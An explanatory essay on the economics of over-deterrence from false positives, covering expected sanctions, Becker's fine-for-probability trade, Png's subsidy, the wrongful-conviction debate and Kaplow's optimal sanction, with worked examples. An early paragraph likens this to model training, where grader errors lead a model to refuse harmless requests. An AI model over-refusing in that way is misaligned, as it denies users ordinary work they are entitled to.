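# Over-deterrence from false positives: how mistaken sanctions discourage legitimate acts

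## Sanctions, detection and the two kinds of error

Over-deterrence from false positives is the loss of useful activity that occurs when penalties meant for harmful acts sometimes fall on harmless ones. People who know that an inspector or court may wrongly penalize them give up worthwhile activities or take expensive precautions. Economists who study law enforcement treat a penalty roughly as a price and look for the price that works best once the cost of police, courts and prisons is included. Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, trace this approach to Montesquieu, Beccaria and Bentham in the eighteenth century. After Bentham, economists mostly neglected it until the late 1960s, but several hundred articles have appeared since.

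The same structure occurs in training language models. A model loses reward each time a grader (a person or program that judges its outputs) flags an output as breaking a rule. Graders make mistakes, and a model that loses reward for harmless answers may learn to refuse harmless requests, which researchers call over-refusal.

### The expected sanction

A sanction is a loss, such as a fine or a prison term, that an enforcer imposes on anyone it finds to have committed a harmful act. Enforcers catch only some offenders, so a person deciding whether to act must consider the expected sanction, which is the sanction multiplied by the probability of incurring it.

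*Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1998) gives the standard example, in which an act does $1,000 of harm and the authorities detect it 25% of the time. A fine of $4,000 then produces an expected fine of $1,000, which equals the harm. In general, the right fine is *h/p*, where *h* is the harm and *p* is the probability of detection. This formula goes back to Bentham.

The expected fine should match the harm, rather than be as high as possible, because some harmful acts have benefits that exceed their harm. Suppose a firm can either discharge a pollutant, which does $1,000 of damage, or truck the waste to a disposal site. If trucking costs $700, an expected fine of $1,000 persuades the firm to truck. If trucking costs $1,500, the firm discharges the pollutant and risks the fine, which leaves society $500 better off than trucking would. Doubling the fine to $8,000 raises the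 expected fine to $2,000, so the firm spends $1,500 to prevent $1,000 of damage. This is over-deterrence, which occurs when deterrence is so strong that people give up acts whose benefit exceeds their harm. A fine that is too high can cause it even when no one makes a mistake.

This example assumes that people are risk neutral, meaning that they mind a 25% chance of losing $4,000 exactly as much as a certain loss of $1,000. It also assumes that the offender's gain counts as a social benefit. Some economists, including George Stigler, have questioned the second assumption, because it is odd to count a thief's pleasure in the theft as a benefit. Leaving out such gains would raise the best sanction, possibly to a level that stops the act altogether. But the objection has little force for the acts that matter most here, which are benign acts. These are harmless and useful acts, such as driving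 home sober, that an enforcer can mistake for harmful ones, and their benefits clearly should count.

### Severe sanctions and rare checks

Detection costs money, while a fine costs society almost nothing except the expense of collecting it, because the treasury gains what the offender loses. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, therefore argued that if only the product of the fine and its probability matters to offenders, an enforcer can save money by lowering the probability and raising the fine to compensate.

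In the running example, the authorities raise the fine from $4,000 to $10,000 and lower the probability of detection from 25% to 10%. The expected fine stays at $1,000, so the same people commit the act, but the police budget shrinks. By the same reasoning, a fine of $100,000 with a 1% chance of detection would deter just as well and cost even less to enforce. The fine can keep rising until it equals everything the offender owns. Becker did not set this limit formally, but later writers did, and they concluded that for risk-neutral offenders the best fine is the largest they can pay.

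The argument even supports a little under-deterrence. When the expected fine equals the harm, relaxing enforcement slightly leads a few more people to commit the act. Their gains are about as large as the harm they cause, so society loses almost nothing from their acts and saves on enforcement.

Becker noted reasons to stop well short of the extreme. Judges and juries may refuse to convict when the punishment is very harsh. Judges also commonly believed that offenders respond more to the chance of conviction than to the size of the punishment, and early studies of American felony data supported this view. In Becker's framework, that means offenders like risk, so a rare, severe penalty deters them less than a frequent, moderate one with the same average. Rare, severe fines deter people who dislike risk well enough, but those who still commit the act face a small chance of ruin, which Polinsky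 and Shavell count as a real social cost. They therefore find that the best fine for such people is generally below the maximum.

Actual enforcement follows half of Becker's advice, since checks are rare but fines are often small. In the American figures that Polinsky and Shavell collected, mostly from the 1980s and 1990s, the likelihood of arrest was 13.8% for burglary, 16.5% for arson and only about 0.3% for drunk driving. The tax authority audited 1.7% of individual returns in 1995. Most parking fines were under $50, and the usual civil penalty for underpaid income tax was about 20% of the shortfall. For drunk driving, one estimate put the expected fine at $12.82 and the expected harm at $47.77, in 1986 dollars. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that society should probably deter more in many areas, and that fines could be much higher.

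At an arrest rate of 0.3%, the formula *h/p* gives a fine of about $16,000 for $47.77 of expected harm. That fine is defensible if everyone who pays it was drunk, but a sober driver convicted because of a faulty device would pay it too.

### The two errors at the roadside

Polinsky and Shavell illustrate error with police who stop drivers at random and test them for alcohol. In a false positive, the enforcer treats a harmless act as harmful, as when the test overstates the alcohol in a sober driver's blood and the driver is punished. In a false negative, the enforcer examines a harmful act and lets it go, as when the test understates the alcohol in a drunk driver's blood. A drunk driver whom the police never stop is neither kind of error, because the probability of detection accounts for that case.

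Lawyers speak of wrongful conviction and wrongful acquittal. Much of the literature calls the first a type I error and the second a type II error, but Polinsky and Shavell reverse the labels in their 1998 survey.

The number of people hurt by a given false positive rate depends on who takes the test. The table below is based on 100,000 hypothetical random tests with a device that fails 1% of sober drivers and passes 10% of drunk ones. Only the share of drivers who are drunk varies between rows.

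| Drivers over the limit | Drunk drivers who fail | Sober drivers who fail | Sober share of all who fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45,000 | 500 | 1% |
| 10% | 9,000 | 900 | 9% |
| 1% | 900 | 990 | 52% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 999 | 92% |

The device is equally accurate in every row. A failed test is nearly always right when half the drivers are drunk. If only one driver in a thousand is drunk, nearly all failed tests are wrong, because the 1% of sober drivers who fail far outnumber the few drunk drivers who do. Scientific American's *The paradoxical math of false alarms* gives a medical example similar to the last row, in which testing 1,000 people for a disease that one of them has, with a test that errs for 1% of the healthy, yields about ten false alarms and one true case.

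Official counts show that real breath tests have a false positive rate below 1%. Australia's National Road Safety Data Hub reports 10.3 million random breath tests in 2024, of which 57,801, or about 0.6%, were positive. A device that failed 1% of sober drivers would have produced over 100,000 positives, so even if every positive was wrong, the false positive rate could not have been much above half a percent. But a rate of 0.1% would still mean roughly 10,000 sober drivers with a positive result, more than one in six of the positives. In the same year, police ran 500,683 roadside drug tests, of which 52,411, or about 10.5%, were positive. Even a 1% error rate could account for only about 5,000 of those positives, less than a tenth.

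A positive roadside result is also not yet a sanction. In the United States, officers use hand-held screeners to establish probable cause for an arrest, and these are separate from the evidential devices, according to NHTSA, the federal road-safety agency. A second test removes many false positives, provided the cause of the first error does not also affect the second device.

The last column of the table helps a judge decide how far to trust a failed test, but it is much less useful for predicting what drivers will do. A sober driver who meets a checkpoint runs the same 1% risk in every row, however many drunk drivers are on the road that night. That personal risk, together with the size of the fine, might change the driver's plans. The mix of drivers changes how many innocent people face that risk.

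Becker's trade of less frequent detection for higher fines also affects innocent people when some of them are wrongly convicted. Suppose police test 25% of drivers, 1% of the sober drivers tested are wrongly convicted, and the fine is $4,000. Out of 100,000 sober drivers, 250 pay a total of $1 million. If police instead test 10% and the fine is $10,000, 100 sober drivers pay the same total. The average loss is still $10 per sober driver, but it is concentrated on fewer people, which leaves risk-neutral drivers indifferent and makes risk-averse ones worse off. Because people who obey the law usually far outnumber those who break it, this added risk can matter a lot in choosing a fine.

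### Three choices that a false positive can distort

A driver who may fail the test even when sober has to reconsider whether to stay sober, whether to drive at all, and how far below the legal limit to keep.

The law is trying to influence a driver's decision to stay sober, and false positives weaken that influence. Sober drivers also risk a fine, so staying sober reduces a driver's expected fine by less. Economists call this effect dilution. False negatives have the same effect because they lower the expected fine for driving drunk. If the number of checks cannot change, the obvious remedy is to raise the fine enough to restore the gap between the expected fines for drunk and sober driving.

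The risk of a mistaken fine affects the decision to drive like a tax on every sober trip. Some people will stop making harmless trips. Other researchers in this literature would call this chilling, which means that people abandon benign acts because an enforcer might sanction them by mistake. The higher fine that corrects dilution makes chilling worse because it raises the tax. A lower fine or a subsidy for driving would bring these drivers back.

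The third decision arises because the law permits a little alcohol. A driver who could lawfully have one glass may refuse it, or wait hours before setting off, to leave room for a bad reading. This caution reduces the chance of a wrongful fine, so it can benefit the driver even when it does almost nothing for anybody's safety. A larger fine increases that benefit. Mistaken acquittals have the opposite effect, because they tempt some drivers to leave less margin. But Schwartz (1998), in *Legal Error*, reports that under the usual assumptions the incentive to take excessive care is stronger unless courts' judgements of what is reasonable vary a great deal.

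Some economists have found that legal error makes people comply too little, and others that it makes them take too much care. Schwartz reconciles these results by explaining that the first group models compliance as a yes-or-no choice, such as whether to drive drunk or sober, while the second treats care as a matter of degree, such as how fast to drive. Many real activities involve both kinds of choice, along with the option of not taking part.

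Dilution is a reason to raise the sanction, while withdrawal from harmless activity and, usually, excessive care are reasons to lower it, yet the enforcer has to announce a single fine. Better tests would ease all three problems, but they cost money. Raising the evidence threshold, the strength of evidence above which the enforcer imposes a sanction, is cheaper. It spares more of the innocent but also lets more of the guilty go. Which effect should take priority depends on how often enforcers err and how strongly people respond, and Schwartz found almost no evidence on either in 1998.

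## How false positives weaken the reason to comply

Errors weaken deterrence by narrowing the gap between the fine people can expect if they offend and the fine they can expect if they comply.

### The condition for offending

The firm in the earlier example can either discharge a pollutant, which does $1,000 of damage, or truck its waste to a disposal site. Inspectors visit 25% of firms at random, take a water sample, and impose a $4,000 fine if the laboratory reports a discharge. Suppose the laboratory misses the discharge in 20% of samples from firms that discharged and wrongly reports one in 10% of samples from firms that trucked their waste.

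Polinsky and Shavell describe such a situation with five quantities. The gain from offending is *g*, here the trucking bill that the firm avoids. The fine is *f*, and *p* is the probability that the authorities examine the firm. If they examine it, *εA* is the chance that a guilty firm is mistakenly acquitted, and *εC* is the chance that an innocent firm is mistakenly convicted.

A firm that discharges keeps *g* and expects to pay *p*(1 − *εA*)*f*, which is 0.25 × 0.8 × $4,000, or $800. A firm that trucks its waste gains nothing and still expects to pay *p* *εC* *f*, which is 0.25 × 0.1 × $4,000, or $100. The firm therefore offends if

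*g* − *p*(1 − *εA*)*f* > −*p* *εC* *f*

Moving the fines to the right-hand side and collecting terms gives

*g* > (1 − *εA* − *εC*)*pf*

With these numbers the right-hand side is 0.7 × 0.25 × $4,000, or $700. With a perfect laboratory it would be $1,000. The laboratory's errors therefore lead firms whose trucking bill is between $700 and $1,000 to discharge, although the damage exceeds what they save. False negatives account for $200 of the $300 in lost deterrence, and false positives account for the other $100.

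The derivation assumes that firms are risk neutral and that the law fines any firm found to have caused the harm, however careful it was. It also uses the same *p* for offenders and non-offenders, which is right for random visits but will matter later. Polinsky and Shavell also assume that *εA* and *εC* add up to less than one, so that an offender is more likely to fail the test than a firm that complied. If they added up to exactly one, the laboratory's report would carry no information about the firm's conduct, so obeying the law would not lower the expected fine, and no fine, however large, would deter violations.

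### Why the two errors count equally

The condition depends only on the sum of the two error rates. If the laboratory instead missed 10% of real discharges and wrongly reported 20% of innocent firms, an offender would expect to pay $900 and a complying firm $200, and the difference would again be $700. False negatives lower the expected penalty for offending and false positives raise it for complying, so an equal increase in either rate weakens a firm's reason to comply by the same amount.

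Polinsky and Shavell credit the economist Ivan Png with first emphasizing, in 1986, that mistaken convictions weaken deterrence. Nicita and Rizzolli also credit him in *In dubio pro reo* (2014), and note that Harris had already added wrongful convictions to Becker's model in 1970. The underlying idea may predate Png's paper, since the judge and legal scholar Richard Posner had argued that accurate courts deter better because they raise the return to being innocent.

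Equal increases in the false positive and false negative rates weaken deterrence equally, but they can involve very different numbers of mistakes. If police randomly test 100,000 drivers, 1% of whom are drunk, raising the false positive rate by one percentage point convicts 990 more sober drivers, while raising the false negative rate by one point lets ten more drunk drivers go. Since both changes weaken deterrence by the same amount, letting one drunk driver go weakens it 99 times as much as convicting one sober driver.

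Even when the two errors are compared as rates, their effects are equal only if the innocent and the guilty receive the same punishment and mind it equally. *Do Wrongfully Convicted Defendants Receive Higher Punishments?* (Sarel, 2018) models judges who give lighter sentences when the evidence is weaker. Innocent defendants tend to face weaker evidence, so they get lighter sentences on average, and false positives reduce deterrence less. If wrongly convicted firms paid only half the fine in the pollution example, false positives would reduce deterrence by $50 instead of $100. According to *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence* (Rizzolli and Stanca, 2012), risk aversion and loss aversion have the opposite effect, making false positives reduce deterrence more than false negatives do.

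### Less reliable evidence, higher fine

The condition also gives the size of the higher fine that corrects dilution when the number of inspections cannot change. If the only aim is to make firms weigh the harm correctly, the right-hand side has to equal the harm *h*, so the fine must be

*f* = *h* / [(1 − *εA* − *εC*)*p*]

For a harm of $1,000, the fine is $1,000 / (0.7 × 0.25), or about $5,714 instead of $4,000. An offender then expects to pay about $1,143 and a complying firm about $143. This restores the $1,000 difference but also raises the amount innocent firms expect to pay.

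The fine needed to deter violations rises faster as the error rates approach the point where the test is useless. It is $8,000 when the error rates add up to 0.5 and $40,000 when they add up to 0.9. Many offenders could not pay that much. A firm that owns only $5,000 could not pay even the $5,714 fine, so the authorities would have to inspect about 29% of firms instead of 25% to deter it equally well.

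Better testing is the alternative to a higher fine. If the laboratory eliminated its false positives, the required fine would drop to $5,000. Eliminating false negatives instead would lower it to about $4,444, because the laboratory's false negative rate is twice its false positive rate. Polinsky and Shavell note that spending on accuracy can be worthwhile for this reason, even apart from fairness.

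They also consider an authority that can choose both the fine and the number of inspections. Becker's argument for severe but rare fines still holds despite the errors. Doubling the fine to about $11,429 and halving inspections to 12.5% keeps the difference at $1,000 and saves half the inspectors' time, so for risk-neutral firms the best fine is still the largest they can pay. The effect on the inspection budget is less clear. Errors increase the number of inspections needed for a given level of deterrence, but they also make inspections a worse use of money, because each one produces only 70% of the deterrence it would with a perfect laboratory.

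Polinsky and Shavell show that a similar argument applies to prison. Even when innocent people may be jailed, the longest term remains best if people are risk neutral or risk averse about time in prison. A longer term lets the authorities cut the probability of detection at least in proportion, so the total time that innocent people serve stays the same or falls.

### When the court convicts the wrong person

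Everything so far concerns monitoring, in which enforcers check a share of all acts and may misjudge what they see. Much criminal law works by investigation instead. When a bank reports a robbery, for example, the police look for the robber, and the court may convict an innocent person of a crime that somebody else committed.

In *Does Wrongful Conviction Lower Deterrence?* (2004; journal version 2006), Lando argues that the standard result does not apply to this kind of error. He distinguishes mistakes about the act from mistakes about identity. Both can happen in speeding cases, since a radar device can misread a car's speed and a clerk can misread its number plate. A misread speed fits Polinsky and Shavell's condition, because a driver who keeps to the limit risks a false reading and a driver who speeds risks a true one. But a driver can receive a ticket meant for another car whether or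 not they were speeding.

Suppose the radar never overstates speed, *s* is the sanction, and *ε3* is the chance of being sanctioned for someone else's offence. A driver who speeds expects to lose (1 − *εA*)*s* + *ε3* *s*, and a driver who does not speed expects to lose *ε3* *s*. The difference, (1 − *εA*)*s*, is the driver's incentive to comply, and it does not depend on *ε3*. The same holds for someone thinking about robbing a bank. If nobody robs it, there is no robbery to investigate, so a person who stays home runs no risk of being falsely convicted of it. The risk of being convicted of a different robbery across town remains whether or not that person robs the bank.

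Garoupa and Rizzolli (2012), in *Wrongful Convictions Do Lower Deterrence*, reply that this leaves out the person who committed the crime. Whenever a court convicts the wrong person, the culprit goes free, at least for that offence. Identity errors should therefore lower deterrence by raising the culprit's chance of escape. They illustrate the dispute with a $50 fine and a 50% chance that a criminal is convicted. The table sets out their numbers, and its last column gives the gain above which a person offends.

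| Situation | Expected fine if guilty | Expected fine if innocent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No wrongful convictions | $25 | $0 | $25 |
| Mistakes about the act convict 10% of the innocent | $25 | $5 | $20 |
| Mistakes about identity hit everyone with 10% probability; culprits' own risk stays at 50% | $30 | $5 | $25 |
| The same, but culprits' own risk falls to 40% | $25 | $5 | $20 |

Lando's argument corresponds to the third row and Garoupa and Rizzolli's to the fourth. They agree on how to calculate the difference but disagree about whether the culprit's risk of conviction falls when courts convict more of the wrong people.

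Garoupa and Rizzolli assume that the number of culprits who escape equals the number of people convicted of someone else's crime. In their model, more identity errors therefore mean that more culprits escape, and the crime rate rises. Lando's result holds in this model only if mistakes about the act fall by 1/*n* percentage points for each one-point rise in identity errors, where *n* is the share of the population that offends. If one person in ten offends, mistakes about the act would have to fall by ten points for each one-point rise in identity errors. Garoupa and Rizzolli see no general reason why this should happen.

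But under the equation, a culprit escapes only when somebody else is wrongly convicted, and many crimes end with no conviction. Garoupa and Rizzolli's own dollar example starts with half of all criminals escaping and nobody wrongly convicted, which the equation rules out. They mention that one could allow several escapes for each wrongful conviction, but a fixed ratio would still make the two rise together.

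Obidzinski and Oytana (2017), in *How does the probability of wrongful conviction affect the standard of proof?*, separate a culprit's chance of escape from the chance that an innocent person is convicted. In their model, some escapes lead to a false conviction and others leave the case unsolved. The share of escapes that end in a false conviction can therefore rise without changing the culprit's chance of escape. When that happens, the minimum gain that leads people to offend also stays the same.

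Who is right therefore depends on whether the police would have caught the culprit if they had not convicted an innocent person. Garoupa and Rizzolli are right if they would have. If the case would have gone unsolved anyway, the false conviction leaves the culprit no better off, and Lando is right.

### How large the indirect effects could be

Lando had anticipated this reply and tried to estimate the size of the effect. He assumes that wrongful convictions amount to 10% of all offences, which he considers very high for most serious crimes, and that 30% of them stop an investigation that would have found the culprit. Eliminating every wrongful conviction would then raise a culprit's chance of conviction by only three percentage points. In the $50 example, identity errors on this scale would lower the difference from $25 to $23.50. Both inputs are assumptions, so the estimate shows that the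 effect can be small but does not measure it. Lando also argues that detectives who close one case move on to others, where their work deters crime too. He makes an exception for criminals who frame somebody, because they can count on a false conviction to end the search.

False positives also weaken the reason to comply when somebody else may commit the crime that a person passes up. A mugger known to the police may reason that if he leaves a victim alone, somebody else will commit the robbery and he will get the blame. Lando puts the chance that somebody else commits the robbery at 50%, the chance that a wrong person is then arrested and convicted at 10%, and the number of other suspects at ten. The mugger's risk of being wrongly convicted if he holds back is then about 0.5%.

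Two punishments may also hurt less than twice as much as one. A person who already risks prison for someone else's crime may be less frightened by the added threat of prison for his own. Large fines can have the reverse effect, since each further dollar hurts a risk-averse person more. Lando considers either effect tiny for any one person, because the risk of wrongful conviction is spread across the whole population. With five murders a year per 100,000 people, even a court that picked murderers at random would give an innocent person only a five in 100,000 chance of being convicted.

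That last argument has a limit. Many innocent people share the risk of a false conviction, but each false conviction benefits one culprit. The effect on culprits therefore depends on the number of false convictions per crime, and a large population doesn't reduce it.

Wrongful convictions can also weaken the stigma of a criminal record. Mungan (2017), in *Wrongful Convictions, Deterrence, and Stigma Dilution*, points out that a record means less when more of the people who have one are innocent. Employers then have less reason to avoid convicted applicants, so guilty people lose less when convicted. This could happen whichever kind of mistake led to the wrongful convictions. Mungan also notes that economists have not agreed on whether wrongful convictions lower deterrence.

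Even if identity errors leave behaviour unchanged, they make each crime more harmful to society. In Obidzinski and Oytana's model, every crime creates a risk that an innocent person goes to prison for it, and the offender ignores this risk. Suppose that one crime in ten ends this way, and that a prison term is as bad for the prisoner as losing $50,000 and costs the state another $25,000. Each crime then does an average of $7,500 in harm beyond its direct harm, which gives society a stronger reason to deter it.

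### When courts act only after harm

Lando and Mungan (2018), in *The effect of type-1 error on deterrence*, maintain that identity errors do not in themselves lower deterrence. They also challenge the equal weighting for mistakes about the act, where Lando had accepted it for yes-or-no choices. Error rates describe what happens once a case reaches a court, and people who obey the law may reach court less often. If offenders face examination with probability *p* and non-offenders with a lower probability *q*, the condition for offending becomes

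*g* > [*p*(1 − *εA*) − *q* *εC*]*f*

An additional point of false negatives is now weighted by *p*, and an additional point of false positives only by *q*.

Suppose a substandard chemical storage tank has a 10% chance of rupturing and a sound one has a 1% chance. The regulator examines a company's tank only after a spill, and fines the company if it judges the tank substandard. It can therefore mistake a sound tank for a substandard one only in the 1% of cases where a sound tank ruptures. A given rise in the false positive rate weakens deterrence a tenth as much as the same rise in the false negative rate, which applies to the 10% of substandard tanks that rupture. If sound tanks never ruptured, the regulator would never examine them, and false positives of this kind would not weaken the incentive to comply.

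Png's equal weighting is therefore right for random breath tests, random tax audits and other monitoring that reaches the innocent and the guilty equally often. It overstates the effect of false positives on the choice to comply when enforcers act only after harm occurs and the lawful act seldom causes harm. Lando and Mungan are right about the direct effect of mistakes about identity, but Garoupa and Rizzolli are right when a false conviction ends a search that would have found the culprit.

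## Withdrawal from legitimate activity and the case for a lower sanction

Raising the fine to $5,714 restores a firm's reason to truck its waste, but even a firm that trucks then expects to pay $143 in mistaken fines. A firm that would earn only $100 after paying for trucking now does better to close, although it harms nobody and its work is worth $100. A firm that cannot afford to truck and would earn $1,100 by discharging its waste also closes, because it expects to pay $1,143 in fines, although its earnings would exceed the harm by $100.

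The original $4,000 fine charged firms that trucked $100 too much and firms that discharged $200 too little, so too few clean firms operated and too many dirty ones did. Polinsky and Shavell note that errors can leave total activity either too high or too low. The higher fine overcharges every firm by $143, so activity can only be too low.

### Png's fine and subsidy

Png proposed a remedy in a 1986 paper on accidents, *Optimal Subsidies and Damages in the Presence of Judicial Error*. The authority keeps the higher fine and pays a subsidy to everyone who takes part in the activity. In the pollution example, the right subsidy is $143 per firm. A firm that trucks then expects to lose nothing, and a firm that discharges expects to lose $1,000. Firms still choose correctly between trucking and discharging, because the subsidy doesn't change the difference between these expected losses. They also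 choose correctly whether to operate, because no firm expects to pay more than the harm it does.

Wrongful fines cover the cost of the subsidy when every firm trucks. If 1,000 firms operate and all of them truck, inspectors visit 250 and the laboratory wrongly reports 25, which pay about $143,000 in total. The 1,000 subsidies add up to the same amount. In effect the authority returns the wrongful fines to the firms as a group, because it can't tell which fines were wrongful.

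The information the authority needs is a bigger obstacle. It has to know how often the laboratory wrongly reports a discharge. If it believes the rate is 5% when it is 10%, it will pay about $71 per firm at this fine, and some harmless firms will still close. It also needs a list of everyone who takes part, and it has to pay offenders as well, since it doesn't know who they are. And it has to keep out companies that sign up for the money without running the risk, such as a company with no waste to sample, which would collect $143 and never fail a test.

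One way to avoid needing the list of firms is to pay only those that pass an inspection. Suppose each inspected firm with a clean sample receives $571, and each one with a positive sample pays $5,143. An inspected firm that trucked has a 90% chance of the payment and a 10% chance of the fine, so it expects to break even. An inspected firm that discharged expects to lose $4,000. Since inspectors visit a quarter of firms, a firm planning to discharge expects to lose $1,000. This gives the same incentives as Png's scheme, but it still depends on knowing both error rates.

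Chakraborty and McAfee, in *Let the Punishment Fit the Crime*, study when payments of this sort can work for people who differ. They credit Png with showing that the authority needs both a penalty and a subsidy, and note that a suitable pair always exists in his setting. It may not exist when the same schedule of payments has to suit people who benefit differently from the activity. For such a schedule to work, they require the evidence to distinguish any two patterns of behaviour that do different amounts of harm on average.

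This can fail when firms have a third option. Suppose a firm can also discharge half its waste, which does $500 of harm, and the laboratory still reports only "clean" or "discharge". If half-discharges fail the test 70% of the time, a firm that chooses this option expects to pay about $857, because expected payments rise in proportion to the failure rate, from $0 at 10% to $1,000 at 80%. No pair of payments can lower that to $500 without making the expected payment wrong for one of the other two options. If all firms were alike, the authority would only have to make the best option the most attractive. When firms differ, some should truck their waste, some should discharge half and some should discharge everything, so all three expected payments have to be right. A laboratory that measured the pollutant's concentration could solve the problem, because the authority could then charge different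 amounts for different readings.

Chakraborty and McAfee also give an approximate schedule that requires only the mean and variance of the measurement error, which they think authorities could often find out. Their results assume that people are risk-neutral and that payments cause no economic distortion.

Factories are easy to subsidize because they stay in one place and often need a permit. Most benign acts leave no record until an enforcer examines them. To subsidize sober trips, a police force would have to count them, and a competition authority would have to do the same for honest price cuts. Both would also have to defend paying people who later turned out to be offenders. These difficulties explain why authorities rarely pay such subsidies. They can't instead compensate only the people they wrongly fined, because if they could identify those people, they would not have fined them.

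Sometimes a subsidy would be a mistake. Polinsky and Shavell note that when the law penalizes only those who break a standard, people who meet it pay nothing for any harm they still cause. A driver whose car passes the emissions test still pollutes, but has no reason to consider that pollution when deciding how far to drive. Such drivers drive too much, and an occasional wrongful fine discourages some of the excess. If each clean firm in the example still did $143 of unavoidable damage, the wrongful fines would be exactly the right tax. Polinsky and Shavell therefore expect too much activity under such rules unless wrongful convictions are common enough to reverse the effect. The case for a subsidy, or for a lower sanction instead, is strongest when the benign act does no harm.

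### The best sanction when there is no subsidy

Without a subsidy, one sanction must both deter harmful acts and avoid discouraging benign ones. Kaplow (2012) models this conflict in *On the Optimal Burden of Proof*. He separates people who could do harm from people who could only be mistaken for them. In one of his examples, from competition law, an ordinary promotional discount may look like predatory pricing, where a firm sets low prices to drive out rivals.

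The model has two groups of firms. Firms in the first group can commit a harmful act, which does harm *h*, and firms in the second can commit a benign act that looks similar. The second group has *γ* firms for every firm in the first. Each firm knows which act it can commit and what the act is worth to it, but the authority knows neither. The authority examines a share *π* of all acts and imposes the sanction *s* when the evidence exceeds a threshold. It sanctions an examined harmful act with probability *pH* and an examined benign act with the lower probability *pB*.

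A risk-neutral firm acts if the act is worth more than the expected sanction, which is *π* *pH* *s* for a harmful act and *π* *pB* *s* for a benign one. Kaplow measures social welfare as the benefits of all acts that go ahead, minus the harm and the cost of enforcement, and leaves out the sanction because it is a transfer.

The best sanction has a simple formula if benefits in both groups are spread evenly over the same range. This illustration uses Kaplow's welfare measure and holds only if the checking rate and evidence threshold stay fixed. Kaplow doesn't derive the formula, because he lets the authority change both.

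Suppose the authority raises the sanction by one dollar. The expected sanction for a harmful act rises by *π* *pH*, and a number of firms proportional to that amount give up the act. The act was worth *π* *pH* *s* to each of these firms, since they were just on the margin, so society gains *h* − *π* *pH* *s* from each. In the second group, a number of firms proportional to *γ* *π* *pB* give up benign acts, each worth *π* *pB* *s*. At the best sanction the gain equals the loss:

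*π* *pH* (*h* − *π* *pH* *s*) = *γ* *π* *pB* (*π* *pB* *s*)

Solving for *s* gives

*s* = (*h* / *π* *pH*) / [1 + *γ*(*pB* / *pH*)²]

The numerator is again Bentham's rule, harm divided by the probability that an offender pays. The denominator determines how far below that level the authority should set the sanction to protect benign acts.

In a numerical example, with all amounts in thousands of dollars, the harm is 80 and benefits range from 0 to 100. The authority examines 80% of acts, and sanctions half of the harmful acts it examines and 6.25% of the benign ones. A harmful act therefore leads to a sanction 40% of the time and a benign act 5% of the time. The table shows the best sanction as the second group grows. Losses are per firm in the first group, and equal the value of the benign acts that firms give up plus the excess of harm over benefit in the harmful acts that go ahead but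 should not.

| Benign firms per potential offender (*γ*) | Best sanction | Potential offenders who act | Benign acts given up | Loss at the best sanction | Loss at a sanction of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 20% | none exist | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 188 | 25% | 9.4% | 1.9 | 2 |
| 20 | 152 | 39% | 7.6% | 7.6 | 10 |
| 100 | 78 | 69% | 3.9% | 19.5 | 50 |

When no benign acts are at risk, as with a court that never convicts the innocent, the best sanction is 200. The expected sanction is then 80, and only the 20% of potential offenders whose benefit exceeds the harm go ahead. With 100 benign firms for every potential offender (*γ* = 100), the best sanction falls to 78, and more than two thirds of potential offenders act. Keeping the sanction at 200 would be worse, because it would deter a tenth of benign acts, and the lost value would be 50 per potential offender. With no sanction at all,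 the loss would be only 32, because every potential offender would act but no benign firm would hold back.

This reversal happens whenever *γ*(*pB*/*pH*)² is greater than one, which in the example means more than 64 benign firms per potential offender. At exactly 64, the best sanction is 100, half the error-free sanction. If the formula gives a sanction below half of *h*/(*π* *pH*), an authority that would otherwise ignore false positives and apply Bentham's rule would do better to impose no sanction.

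Even a few benign firms justify lowering the sanction somewhat. At a sanction of 200, the last potential offender deterred would have gained 80 and done 80 of harm, so deterring that firm has no net benefit. The last benign firm to hold back gives up an act worth 10. A slightly lower sanction therefore saves useful acts, and the additional harmful acts it allows produce gains that nearly equal their harm. Kaplow reaches the same conclusion about enforcement effort, finding that the authority should stop short of full deterrence even when checks are free.

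The error rates enter the formula as a squared ratio because a higher false positive rate has two effects. More benign firms hold back for each extra dollar of sanction, and the acts at the margin are more valuable because firms have already given up the least valuable ones. Halving the false positive rate in the last row raises the best sanction from 78 to 144. Better tests justify a higher sanction here because the sanction has to stay low enough to protect benign firms. In the previous section they allowed a lower one because the authority had to restore a fixed gap between complying and offending.

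Because of the square, the distribution of false positives also matters. Suppose the second group has 25 firms per potential offender instead of 100, and each faces four times the risk. If every benign firm acted, the number of wrongful sanctions would be the same, but the best sanction would be about 28 instead of 78. A 5% risk deters only firms with little to gain, while a 20% risk also deters firms with more to gain. Kaplow makes the same point about the evidence threshold, finding that errors falling on a small, identifiable group generally discourage more useful activity than errors spread widely.

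### What the calculation depends on

The illustration depends heavily on the assumption that benefits are spread evenly from zero upward. If every benign act is worth at least 20, an expected sanction of 10 discourages nobody, and the best sanction stays at 200 however large the second group is. If many benign acts are worth only a little, the best sanction may be lower than the formula gives. Kaplow warns that when benefits bunch together, a small change in policy can have much larger or smaller effects than in the simple case. An enforcer therefore needs to know how much people value the benign acts that are closest to being abandoned, which can't be worked out from the number of wrongful convictions.

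The example also assumes that the authority examines harmful and benign acts equally often. In the earlier storage tank example, the regulator acts only after a spill, and sound tanks rupture a tenth as often as substandard ones. If the authority examines benign acts a tenth as often, the ratio in the formula falls to a tenth and its square to a hundredth. At *γ* = 100, the best sanction is then about 197, barely below the 200 that would be best without errors. The case for lowering the sanction on these grounds is strong only if checks reach many innocent people or the test is often wrong about them.

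Kaplow also notes that deterring crimes that police investigate after the event reduces the number of innocent suspects, so a heavier sanction can protect some benign acts while discouraging others.

The subsidy would remove the conflict, even with 100 benign firms for every potential offender. A sanction of about 229, combined with a payment of about 11 to every firm that acts, would result in an expected loss of zero for benign firms and 80 for harmful ones. The same error rates therefore justify a sanction of 229 if the authority can pay the subsidy and 78 if it cannot.

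### Lower sanctions or fewer checks

For risk-neutral firms, the formula determines only the product of the sanction and the checking rate. In the last row of the table, the authority examines 80% of acts and imposes a sanction of 78. It could instead examine 8% and impose a sanction of 780. A benign firm would then face a 0.5% chance of losing 780 instead of a 5% chance of losing 78, so its expected loss would still be 3.9. As before, 3.9% of benign firms would hold back and 69% of potential offenders would act.

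False positives make too high an *expected* sanction harmful, but the authority can lower the expected sanction by checking less often. This is Becker's trade of fewer checks for more severe sanctions, and from it Kaplow, like Polinsky and Shavell, concludes that the best sanction for risk-neutral people is the largest possible one. Kaplow also gives a separate reason for this conclusion when the authority can demand stronger evidence.

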